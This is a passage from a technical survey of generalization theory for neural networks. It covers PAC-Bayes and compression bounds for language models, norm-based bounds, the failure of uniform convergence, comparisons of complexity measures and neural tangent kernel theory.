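| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.26% |

Guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token with LLaMA2's vocabulary, so all of these bounds are far from vacuous. The quantized GPT-2 with 124 million parameters also writes good text, unlike the SubLoRA models. To check that the bound of 7.61 bits reflects more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict a token by counting what followed the last few tokens in the training data. The best bound for a Markov chain was 10.5 bits.

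The formula gives a rough estimate of the penalty in each LLaMA2 bound. At 2 bits per weight, the penalty is a little over 1 bit for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 4 bits for the 70-billion-parameter one, so most of the largest model's bound comes from its file size. Larger models had lower training losses, but within each family the bound gets worse with size, whereas engineers find that larger models do better in tests.

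### Why a bound can improve with scale

These comparisons keep the dataset fixed while the model grows, but developers usually increase both. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws of 2022, empirical formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, imply that a computing budget of any size is best spent by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how a generalization bound changes as the model and dataset grow together at that ratio.

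Under the token-level theorem above, the square-root penalty would stay about the same, because file size and token count grow together. Finzi and colleagues replaced Azuma's inequality with one that also uses how much the loss actually varies. If a model has $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and $b$ bits per parameter after quantization, its complexity per token is

$$c \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2,$$

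and their bound is

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + c\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{2c} + \text{quantization error}.$$

The test loss on the left is for a quantized and smoothed version of the model, while the training loss on the right is for the original. The test loss is again measured on tokens redrawn after training passages. The ratio $N/D$ is the number of parameters per token, which stays near 1/20. $\Sigma$ measures the loss variance, which is how far the loss on individual tokens deviates from what the model itself would predict. The term $\sqrt{2c}$ is the penalty for smoothing, and the quantization error is the rise in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

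The new inequality gives a tighter bound when $c$ is small, because its leading term is proportional to $c$ instead of $\sqrt c$. Finzi and colleagues give an example with 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per parameter, so that $c$ is about 1/9. In nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the terms are roughly 1.2 for $c\ln V$, 0.03 for the variance, 0.5 for smoothing and 0.1 for quantization. Together they add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2, whereas guessing at random would give a loss of about 11.

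They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They picked versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and quantized them to 4 bits, leaving out the largest model because it did not quantize properly. For the others, the bound improved steadily with size. The training loss fell, as expected, and so did two parts of the penalty, $\Sigma$ and the quantization error. The measurements of $\Sigma$ fit the curve $0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54}$. The quantization error fell because rounding affects larger models less.

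These two parts are small, however. According to the fitted curve, the variance term falls from about 0.28 nats at 70 million parameters to about 0.12 at 7 billion. The other two terms total about 2 nats at 4 bits per parameter and don't shrink, so most of the penalty is constant. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the lower training loss.

Finzi and colleagues argued that the large terms should shrink too, by estimating a model's information content without counting parameters. In their scheme, a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender transmits the training text token by token, encoding each token in a length equal to the model's current loss on it, and both train their copies on every token as it arrives. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained model. The total encoded length is the area under the training curve. Subtracting the length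 of the text when encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of how much information went into the model.

Since the training curve flattens out, this amount grows more slowly than the dataset. The scaling law predicts growth like $D^{0.63}$, and the Pythia curves gave something close to $D^{0.5}$. The information per token therefore falls as models and datasets grow together, and so does the penalty. For the Pythia models, this estimate is worse than counting 4 bits per parameter, but extrapolation suggests it becomes better at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The argument assumes that the scaling law keeps holding, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why training curves have this shape.

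Other papers base their bounds on something smaller than the full set of parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features in a dictionary of about 16,000 to 25,000. For GPT-2 Small, its bound on the loss is 14.84 bits, slightly below the 15.62 bits for guessing and about twice the measured loss of 7.37. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the performance of a prompt that is optimized while the weights stay fixed. A prompt is much shorter than a description of the network.

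### Fine-tuning in a few thousand bits

The tightest results for a large model so far come from taking the pretrained model as given and compressing the changes made by fine-tuning to an extreme degree. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which many developers now use to teach language models to reason. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, for instance by running unit tests on its code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and counted only the changes made by fine-tuning towards the file size.

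Language models choose tokens at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues handled this by drawing all the random numbers in advance. To pick a token, the computer adds a random number from a fixed distribution to each token's score and takes the highest total, which gives exactly the right probabilities (the "Gumbel-max trick"). An answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model, and the compression bound goes through. With $m$ problems and $k$ attempts at each,

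$$\text{true accuracy} \ge \text{training accuracy} - \Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The bound depends only on the final model, and the route to it can be as extravagant as one likes. Zhu and colleagues used three stages:

1. They trained a "teacher" with ordinary RLVR, using a LoRA update with plenty of capacity.
2. They trained a "student" to imitate the teacher on the student's own attempts. In each of 249 places in the network, the student could adjust only 16 numbers, which makes 3,984 in all.
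3. They rounded these numbers to five possible values and compressed the list.

The resulting files were 3,426 to 7,987 bits long, less than a kilobyte each. On average, they were 14,796 times smaller than the teachers' updates, and the students kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance.

Zhu and colleagues did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into SQL, the database language. Each area had 438,908 to 2.5 million problems. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untuned model's. The largest gain was in SQL, where the untuned model got about 5% right. Part of that gain may just come from learning the answer format, which the checking program enforced strictly.

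The 6 to 11 points are the gap to the *student*'s accuracy. In the three areas other than SQL, compression lowered accuracy by another 6 to 11 points, and the guarantee doesn't cover the teacher, the model a developer would rather use. Using a teacher still gave better bounds. When Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny update directly with RLVR, the bound was 15% worse on average, and an ordinary LoRA update to the 4-billion-parameter model gave only vacuous bounds. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that such small updates work for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

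### Why not just use a test set?

A held-out test set is nearly always better for someone who only wants to know how often a network will be wrong. Dziugaite and Roy could bound the error of their networks at about 3% with held-out images, compared with 16–22% with PAC-Bayes. Using a test set doesn't require compressing the network or adding noise to it, and the result applies to the network people will actually use.

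The bounds in the last column of the table of image bounds, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet, look tight because they are essentially estimates from held-out data. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on one part of the data, centred $P$ on that network, and computed the bound on the rest. They found that nearly all the learning happens in the first step, so the divergence is almost zero and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality applied to the held-out part. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about CIFAR-10, and adds that the best PAC-Bayes bounds are still significantly weaker than ordinary estimates from a train/test split.

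A test set would also have given a better guarantee than the RLVR bound. Each training stage used 64 problems per step for 200 steps, or 12,800 problems, so two stages used at most 6% of even the smallest collection. The rest could have served as a test set. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen problems. If they had chosen them only from the unused problems, Hoeffding's inequality would have guaranteed that the true accuracy was within about 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy, for both the teacher and the student.

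They did use this method for distribution shift. To bound a mathematics model's accuracy on programming, for instance, they assume access to labelled programming problems that were not used in training. The compression term then drops out of the formula. In nine of twelve such pairings, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untuned model's. The method gives no guarantee without labelled examples from the new area.

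Researchers defend these bounds in different ways. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020) proposes "self-certified learning", which uses all the data both to train a network and to certify it, so none has to be set aside. This would be valuable where examples are scarce, as with rare diseases, but the penalty in the bound is also largest when $n$ is small. Zhu and colleagues hope to give developers a guarantee before they deploy a specialized model, but a test set can also provide one. The case for the LLaMA2 bounds is better. Outsiders don't know exactly which texts Meta trained on, so they can't be sure that a collection of older web pages was held out, but the bound is valid whether or not it was. Text written after the model's release would also solve that problem, if there is enough of it.

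Most of these researchers present the bounds as a way to understand generalization rather than to measure error. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the purpose of such bounds is to give "qualitative evidence" that some property of a network, in their case compressibility, matters for generalization. Lotfi and colleagues wanted tight bounds to understand why networks generalize, and Finzi and colleagues put "high-level understanding" ahead of changing how anyone trains a model.

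## Do the bounds explain why networks generalize?

A bound can be true, and even tight, without explaining why a network generalizes. A held-out test set, for example, can give a tight bound on a network's error, but it doesn't show how the error would change with a different architecture or twice the data. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) treats the test set as one extreme, because its estimate depends on every detail of the trained network. The other extreme is the VC dimension, which ignores almost all the details and gets the effects of width and depth wrong. The paper calls for a theory between the two, judged by whether it can predict if the generalization gap will grow or shrink when the training set, architecture or learning rate changes.

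Theorists often defend loose bounds by saying that the constants are poor but the formula contains the right quantities. If so, the bound should at least rise and fall with test error, which even a bound that is far too large can do.

### Norms and margins

After 2016, many theorists looked for quantities in a trained network's weights that could explain why it generalizes. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published a well-known bound based on such quantities in 2017, and Neyshabur and colleagues published a similar one in 2018.

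Both bounds use the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. If the margin is large, small changes to the scores don't change the answer. Both also use the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. For a ReLU network, the product of these norms limits how much a small change in the input can change the output.

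Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is

$$\text{test error} \le \hat L_\gamma + \frac{B\,L\sqrt{k}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i-Z_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}}.$$

Here $\hat L_\gamma$ is the share of the $n$ training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of the inputs, and the network has $L$ layers of width $k$. $W_i$ is the trained weight matrix of layer $i$, and $Z_i$ is its value before training. $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the last factor measures how far training moved the weights. We can choose any $\gamma$. A larger value shrinks the second term but counts more training examples as errors. The 2017 bound measures the distance differently and has no explicit width factor.

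Networks that memorize random labels tend to have larger norms relative to their margins, so these bounds can be larger for random labels than for real ones. For realistic networks the bounds were still far above 1, and the case for them depended on whether they rose and fell with test error.

### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter listed five requirements for a satisfactory bound. It should be small, vary with width and depth as the real generalization gap does, apply to the network that training actually produced, grow when more labels are random, and shrink as the training set grows. They knew of no bound that met all five, and the last requirement had received little attention.

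They tested it on MNIST with networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They trained each network one example at a time until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, and repeated this for training sets of different sizes. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$. But the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. Both bounds therefore increased at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, even though they include a division by $\sqrt n$. Each doubling of the training set cut test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60% or more.

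The older bounds based on counting parameters fall as $1/\sqrt n$, because their numerator depends only on the size of the network. Theorists replaced the parameter count with norms to make the bounds smaller, but the norms grow with the amount of training data.

Choosing a larger $\gamma$ did not help much. With $\gamma$ at the median margin, where half the training examples count as errors, the second term still grew as $n^{0.48}$. Nagarajan and Kolter's explanation of their results on the Locus Lab blog includes a smaller demonstration on artificial data. As the number of examples increases to 16,384, three norm-based bounds grow while test error falls.

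This growth, the most striking part of the result, occurred with a batch size of 1, which engineers rarely use for large networks. With batches of 32, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$, still more slowly than test error, which fell as $n^{-0.44}$. The bounds also changed in the wrong direction with batch size. With 16,384 training examples, smaller batches slightly lowered test error but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100.

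Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate samples of data. The larger the samples were, the farther apart the two trained networks ended up, yet every network on the straight line between them had about the same test error. This suggests that there is a wide region of equally good networks, and that the bounds get worse because training spreads farther across it as the samples grow.

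### Flipping the noise

Shrinking the hypothesis class does not always fix this. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example where even the smallest possible class, which contains only the networks that training would produce on the data in question, gives a nearly vacuous bound.

In the example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input has two parts. The signal is $x_1 = 2y\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise $x_2$ consists of $D$ random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $32/D$, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. Its squared length is therefore about 32, and it is independent of the label.

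The classifier computes $w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$ and answers with the sign of the result. It starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs after multiplying each by its label:

$$w_1 = 2n\,u, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_2^{(i)}.$$

On a new example, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot 2yu = 4y$. The new noise is unrelated to the noise stored in $w_2$, so its contribution mostly cancels out. If $D$ is 1,000 times $n$, what remains is typically about 1 in size. It very rarely changes the sign, so the test error is close to zero.

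On a training example, the noise contributes much more, about $32y$, because $w_2$ contains that example's noise vector. The total is about $36y$. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label unchanged, the total becomes about $4y - 32y = -28y$, so the classifier gets all the altered examples wrong.

The noise distribution is symmetric, so the flipped dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share $\delta$ of datasets, but we must exclude the same datasets for every classifier. Suppose we exclude a quarter of all datasets. Since each excluded dataset has one flipped partner, at least half of all datasets remain together with their partners. Among these, some dataset produces a classifier with almost no test error and 100% error on the flipped partner. The bound must hold for this classifier on the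 flipped partner too, so it must be close to 1, although the true generalization gap is close to 0.

The proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far test error can be above or below error on the dataset. Here the classifier does worse on the flipped dataset than on new data, the opposite of overfitting, and a purely one-sided bound need not cover this case. Theorists usually state PAC-Bayes bounds as one-sided, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that the existing ones are nearly vacuous in this example too.

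Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. The inputs were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the task was to tell which sphere a point was on. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, and its test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$ as the number of training examples $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label. The network's accuracy on these points was 0%, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Near each training point, the decision boundary bulges inwards or outwards past the other sphere, so the network gives the same answer on both spheres. Elsewhere the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, which is correct.

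Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that ordinary deep networks are similar, with a simple overall shape that generalizes well and many tiny irregularities that prevent uniform convergence. The spheres are an artificial task, and they note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay. But the conjecture would explain why nearly all the non-vacuous bounds in the previous section apply to a compressed or noisy version of the network, since compression and noise may remove the irregularities.

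### Bounding a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained classifier in such examples, but apply it to a stand-in. If $h$ is the trained classifier and $\tilde h$ is a simpler one related to it, then

$$L(h) = \underbrace{L(h) - L(\tilde h)}_{\text{cost of the swap}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde h) - \hat L(\tilde h)}_{\text{gap of the stand-in}} + \hat L(\tilde h).$$

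Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. In the linear example, we could set $w_2$ to zero. The remaining classifier has few weights, so its gap is easy to bound, and its predictions on new inputs are almost the same as the original's. Negrea and colleagues construct stand-ins by removing noise or by averaging over part of the randomness in the data. They prove that these stand-ins belong to classes with uniformly small gaps, which gives a bound on the error of the original classifier.

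This is a good answer to the claim that uniform convergence is useless. It works here because the example's designer knows which weights are noise, while nobody can currently split the weights of a real image classifier this way. A compressed network could serve as the stand-in, but we would still have to bound how much the swap changes the error. We could do that by counting how often the two networks disagree on fresh, unlabelled inputs, though this again only measures those two networks and doesn't explain why they agree.

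### Ranking thousands of networks

The examples so far involve a few bounds and fairly simple data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the largest early comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and calculated over 40 complexity measures for them, some taken from bounds and others from experiments.

In their main experiment, they trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three choices for each of seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss so that differences in the loss couldn't predict the gap.

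They then checked whether the networks with higher complexity also had larger generalization gaps. They scored each measure by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks incorrectly. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is exactly backwards. A measure can get a fairly good $\tau$ just by tracking one influential setting. For example, a measure that perfectly reflected depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated $\tau$ among networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth measure would score only 0.11 on this stricter test.

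| Measure | $\tau$, all pairs | Average over single settings | Only depth varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |
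| True gap plus a little noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 |

The path norm combines the products of weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness measures how easily a small, badly chosen change to the weights can raise the training error.

The spectral-norm bound ranked only about 23% of pairs correctly, which is much worse than chance. It was wrong on average for each of the seven settings, so Nagarajan and Kolter's finding was not just an effect of small batches. Sharpness ranked about 74% of pairs correctly, and on the stricter score it even beat a measure made by adding a little noise to the true gap. Sharpness is closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds, which are also lower for weights that tolerate noise. These results are encouraging for those bounds, but sharpness still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

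#### Looking at the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because an average hides the flaw in a theory that is right for most changes but always wrong for one. They compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting (depth, width, learning rate, training set size or dataset), repeated each comparison with different random seeds, and recorded how often each measure predicted the wrong direction. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs, using CIFAR-10 and a collection of photographs of house numbers.

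Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one change. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based ones failed for small, shallow networks. Most measures failed in most cases when the depth changed. A PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it went from 4 to 5.

The test is harsh, since a measure fails it on a single bad case out of hundreds. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the failures as a starting point for finding out where each measure works, and some measures were quite reliable for about 90% of the changes on the house numbers alone. Width was hard to test because the gap barely changed with it in these heavily overparameterized networks. After the team removed the comparisons dominated by noise, only 328 of 4,000 remained.

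The norm of the weights is an awkward explanation for generalization. If we double all the weights of a linear classifier, its answers and error rate don't change, but a bound proportional to the norm doubles. The norm may correlate with good generalization under one training method, because the method and the data together determine both, but changing the norm directly by rescaling the weights doesn't affect generalization.

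### Could a better measure succeed everywhere?

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that an estimate of test error cannot be accurate for all data and all training algorithms if it is based only on the hypothesis class, the training set and the function that training produced.

The idea of the proof is simple. Take $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, pick one of the labellings at random as the truth, and reveal the labels of half the inputs. Consider two learning algorithms:

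- One has the true labelling built in and outputs it. Its error is 0.
- The other outputs a random labelling that agrees with the revealed half. It gets about half of the remaining inputs wrong, so its error is about 1/4.

Both algorithms fit the training set perfectly, and it is impossible to tell from the training set and the output which one was used. Any estimate must therefore be off by at least about 1/8 for one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that this failure affects roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and labelling in this setting.

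An estimate that also uses a full description of the algorithm can do better, but its accuracy is still limited. One example is an algorithm that learns parity functions, which output whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd. With fewer examples than input bits, several parity functions may fit the data, and the algorithm picks one from a preferred family. If the true function is in that family, the error is 0. Otherwise it is 1/2, since two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. The training data are often consistent with both cases, so no estimate can reliably get within 1/4 of the true error.

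The theorems do not rule out a bound that is tight for real networks on real photographs, because they treat every labelling as equally plausible and real photographs are not labelled at random. An explanation of generalization has to include some fact about the data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may not care about tightness in every case, but they sensibly recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized networks state which data or which algorithms it is supposed to be tight for.

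### Is compressibility the explanation?

Wilson thinks the compression and PAC-Bayes bounds already explain most of why networks generalize. Both depend on a preference fixed in advance, such as one for short files. Wilson calls this a "soft inductive bias" because it favours some solutions without ruling out any. The penalty in Wilson's degree-150 polynomial is another example.

This answers Zhang and colleagues' complaint that nobody had a precise measure by which huge networks are simple. Wilson's measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the trained network. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. The resulting bounds distinguish real labels from random ones, as Dziugaite and Roy's did on MNIST.

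Wilson adds that real-world data also tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the fact about the data that Gastpar and colleagues ask for. A preference for short programs works because of this tendency, and it would not help with randomly chosen labels.

So far, this account is convincing about what good solutions have in common but less satisfying about why training finds them. The bound depends on the size of the compressed file, which is known only after someone has trained and compressed the network. Suppose Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network compressed to a much shorter file than the plain network of similar size, which generalized far worse. That would be good evidence for Wilson, but we would still want to know why Inception's architecture leads to shorter files.

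Wilson's partial answer is that flat solutions, where the weights can change without much effect on the loss, take up a larger share of the good fits as a network grows. Training is therefore more likely to land on one. Flat solutions are also more compressible, because their weights can be written with fewer digits. Wilson cites experiments in which people drew random weights until a network fitted the data, and these networks generalized about as well as trained ones. If that holds for large networks, the preference for flat solutions comes mainly from the architecture, not from gradient descent. But drawing weights at random is practical only for very small problems, and why larger models seem to compress better remains, in Wilson's words, a "fascinating open question".

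The evidence that the bounds explain why networks generalize is also mixed. Wilson writes that recent bounds get tighter as models grow, but the LLaMA2 bounds described earlier got looser. Better compression might make them tighten instead, as Finzi and colleagues' estimate of information content suggests.

Compressibility, together with a low training error, is enough to guarantee a low test error, but it isn't necessary for one. The classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example stores a great deal of incompressible noise and still generalizes almost perfectly. In response to a related worry, Wilson points out that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. This is true in many cases, and it makes using the compressed network as a stand-in for the original more plausible.

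#### A more recent test

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures calculated from trained networks are "fragile", because harmless changes to training can alter them drastically. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST with training sets of different sizes. With one common optimizer, the path norm started at around $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimizer, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was around $10^{-1}$ and both rose and fell as the training set grew. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between $10^5$ and $10^6$. Test error barely changed. The path norm had been among the better measures in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, but this result considerably weakens the case for it.

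A standard PAC-Bayes measure was much steadier, but its values were nearly the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the network made far more mistakes on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis also criticize the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, and argue that tightness alone does not make them explanations.

They prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. The bound grows as this probability falls. Louis helped develop this bound, so the comparison is not entirely neutral, but the bound put the three datasets in the right order and roughly reproduced how quickly error falls with more data on each. This success also supports Wilson's view that much of the preference for simple functions exists before training.

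Drawing random weights until a network fits thousands of images would take too long, so Zhang and Louis estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities directly to functions using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The estimate therefore can't reflect features the network learns from the data or effects of the optimizer. Very wide networks with random weights behave like Gaussian processes, and theorists have used a closely related simplification to study training.

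## What does the neural tangent kernel describe?

Neural tangent kernel theory treats a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters. Training the network then amounts to kernel regression, a statistical method that predates modern deep learning and is much easier to analyse.

### Prediction by similarity

A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input $x$ from its similarities to the $n$ training inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

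$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x,x_i).$$

We choose the weights so that the formula gives the correct label for every training example. If $\mathbf K$ is the table of similarities between the training inputs and $y$ is the list of labels, the weights are $\alpha = \mathbf K^{-1}y$.

Suppose two training inputs each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other, and their labels are 1 and 0. The weights are then $4/3$ and $-2/3$. A new input with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the two examples gets the prediction $0.8\cdot\frac43 - 0.4\cdot\frac23 = 0.8$. The second weight is negative because it cancels the first example's influence at the second input, where the label is 0.

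Adding a small number $\delta$, called the ridge, to the diagonal of $\mathbf K$ keeps the weights smaller, but the fit is no longer exact.

### The kernel of a network

Let $\theta_0$ be a network's starting parameters. If training moves them only a little, we can approximate the output by

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how much the output on $x$ changes per unit change in each parameter. The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$ but can be a very complicated function of $x$.

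Now take the squared loss $\frac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. A step of gradient descent changes the parameters by $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)$. To find out how this changes the output on some input $x$, we take the inner product with $\nabla f(x)$:

$$\text{change in } f(x) \approx -\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,K(x,x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

This $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If the output on $x_i$ is too low, the step raises it and also raises the output on every $x$ for which $K(x,x_i)$ is positive. The formula holds for any network if the steps are small enough. But $K$ depends on the current parameters, so it normally changes during training, and its initial value is not enough to predict the result of training.

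A tiny network shows the problem. Let $f(x) = a\cdot b\cdot x$, with parameters $a$ and $b$. The gradient is $(bx, ax)$, so

$$K(x,x') = (a^2+b^2)\,x\,x',$$

which is $2xx'$ when $a=b=1$. Suppose the only training example is $x=1$ with the label 3. A step with $\eta=0.1$ raises both parameters to 1.2. For the input $x=2$, the kernel formula predicts an output of 2.8, while the real output is $1.2\cdot1.2\cdot2 = 2.88$. When training has reached $ab=3$, the kernel is $6xx'$, three times what it was at the start.

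A wide network can combine $m$ such pairs, $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r a_r b_r x$, with every parameter starting at $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The kernel is again $2xx'$. If $m$ is 10,000 and the random signs happen to give $f(x)=x$, each parameter has to move by only about 0.01 to reach $f(x)=3x$, because 20,000 small changes add up. The kernel ends at about $2.0006\,xx'$, so it has hardly changed even though the output has tripled.

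### Infinitely wide networks

Jacot and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in deep, fully connected networks. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel at the start of training depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights, not on which random weights we draw. It then stays constant for any finite training time.

With a constant kernel, we can solve the training equation exactly. If $f_t$ is the list of outputs on the training examples at time $t$, and the steps are very small, then

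$$f_t = y + e^{-\eta\mathbf K t}(f_0 - y).$$

The training error goes to zero if all the eigenvalues of $\mathbf K$ are positive. On new inputs, the fully trained network gives the kernel regression prediction plus a random term left over from its initial output, which averages to zero over many random starts. Jacot and colleagues also tested finite networks and found that the kernel grew noticeably within 200 steps at a width of 500 but stayed almost fixed at a width of 10,000.

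Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the difference between a network's output and its linear approximation is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ throughout training, if the learning rate is below a threshold. They also trained a residual network, a common type of image classifier, with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy and that of its linear approximation rose along nearly the same curve. They suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might behave this way. But they had used wide networks and small learning rates, and the approximation got worse as the dataset grew. Theorists call training that stays close to the linear approximation the lazy regime, because the weights barely move.

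### Proofs that training succeeds

Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted even random labels, although gradient descent on a non-convex loss might get stuck in a poor local minimum. Earlier attempts to prove that training succeeds often assumed normally distributed inputs and labels generated by another network of the same kind. The tangent kernel made more general proofs possible because the squared loss is convex in the network's outputs, though not in its parameters.

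Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave such a proof for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, in which only the first layer learns. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$, the infinite-width kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \cos\varphi\cdot\frac{\pi-\varphi}{2\pi},$$

where the fraction is the probability that a random unit is switched on for both inputs. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf K$ on the training data, which is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. Du and colleagues proved that the squared training error at time $t$ is at most $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$ times its starting value.

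The proof has to rule out that the kernel drifts away before training is finished:

1. While the kernel is close to its starting value, the training error shrinks exponentially.
2. The gradients then shrink exponentially too, which limits how far each unit's weights can travel. The limit gets smaller as $m$ grows.
3. Weights that move so little rarely switch a unit on or off for a training input. The kernel depends only on which units are on, so it stays close to its starting value.

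If $m$ is large enough, none of these steps can be the first to fail. The argument works for any labels of limited size, including random ones, so it explains why Zhang and colleagues' networks could memorize their training data but not why networks generalize.

It requires an enormous width, of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, $n^6$ alone is about $10^{28}$. Two papers released a month later, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), treated deep networks. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reports that proofs for deep networks could require widths of order $n^{24}$, or about $10^{113}$ units for CIFAR-10.

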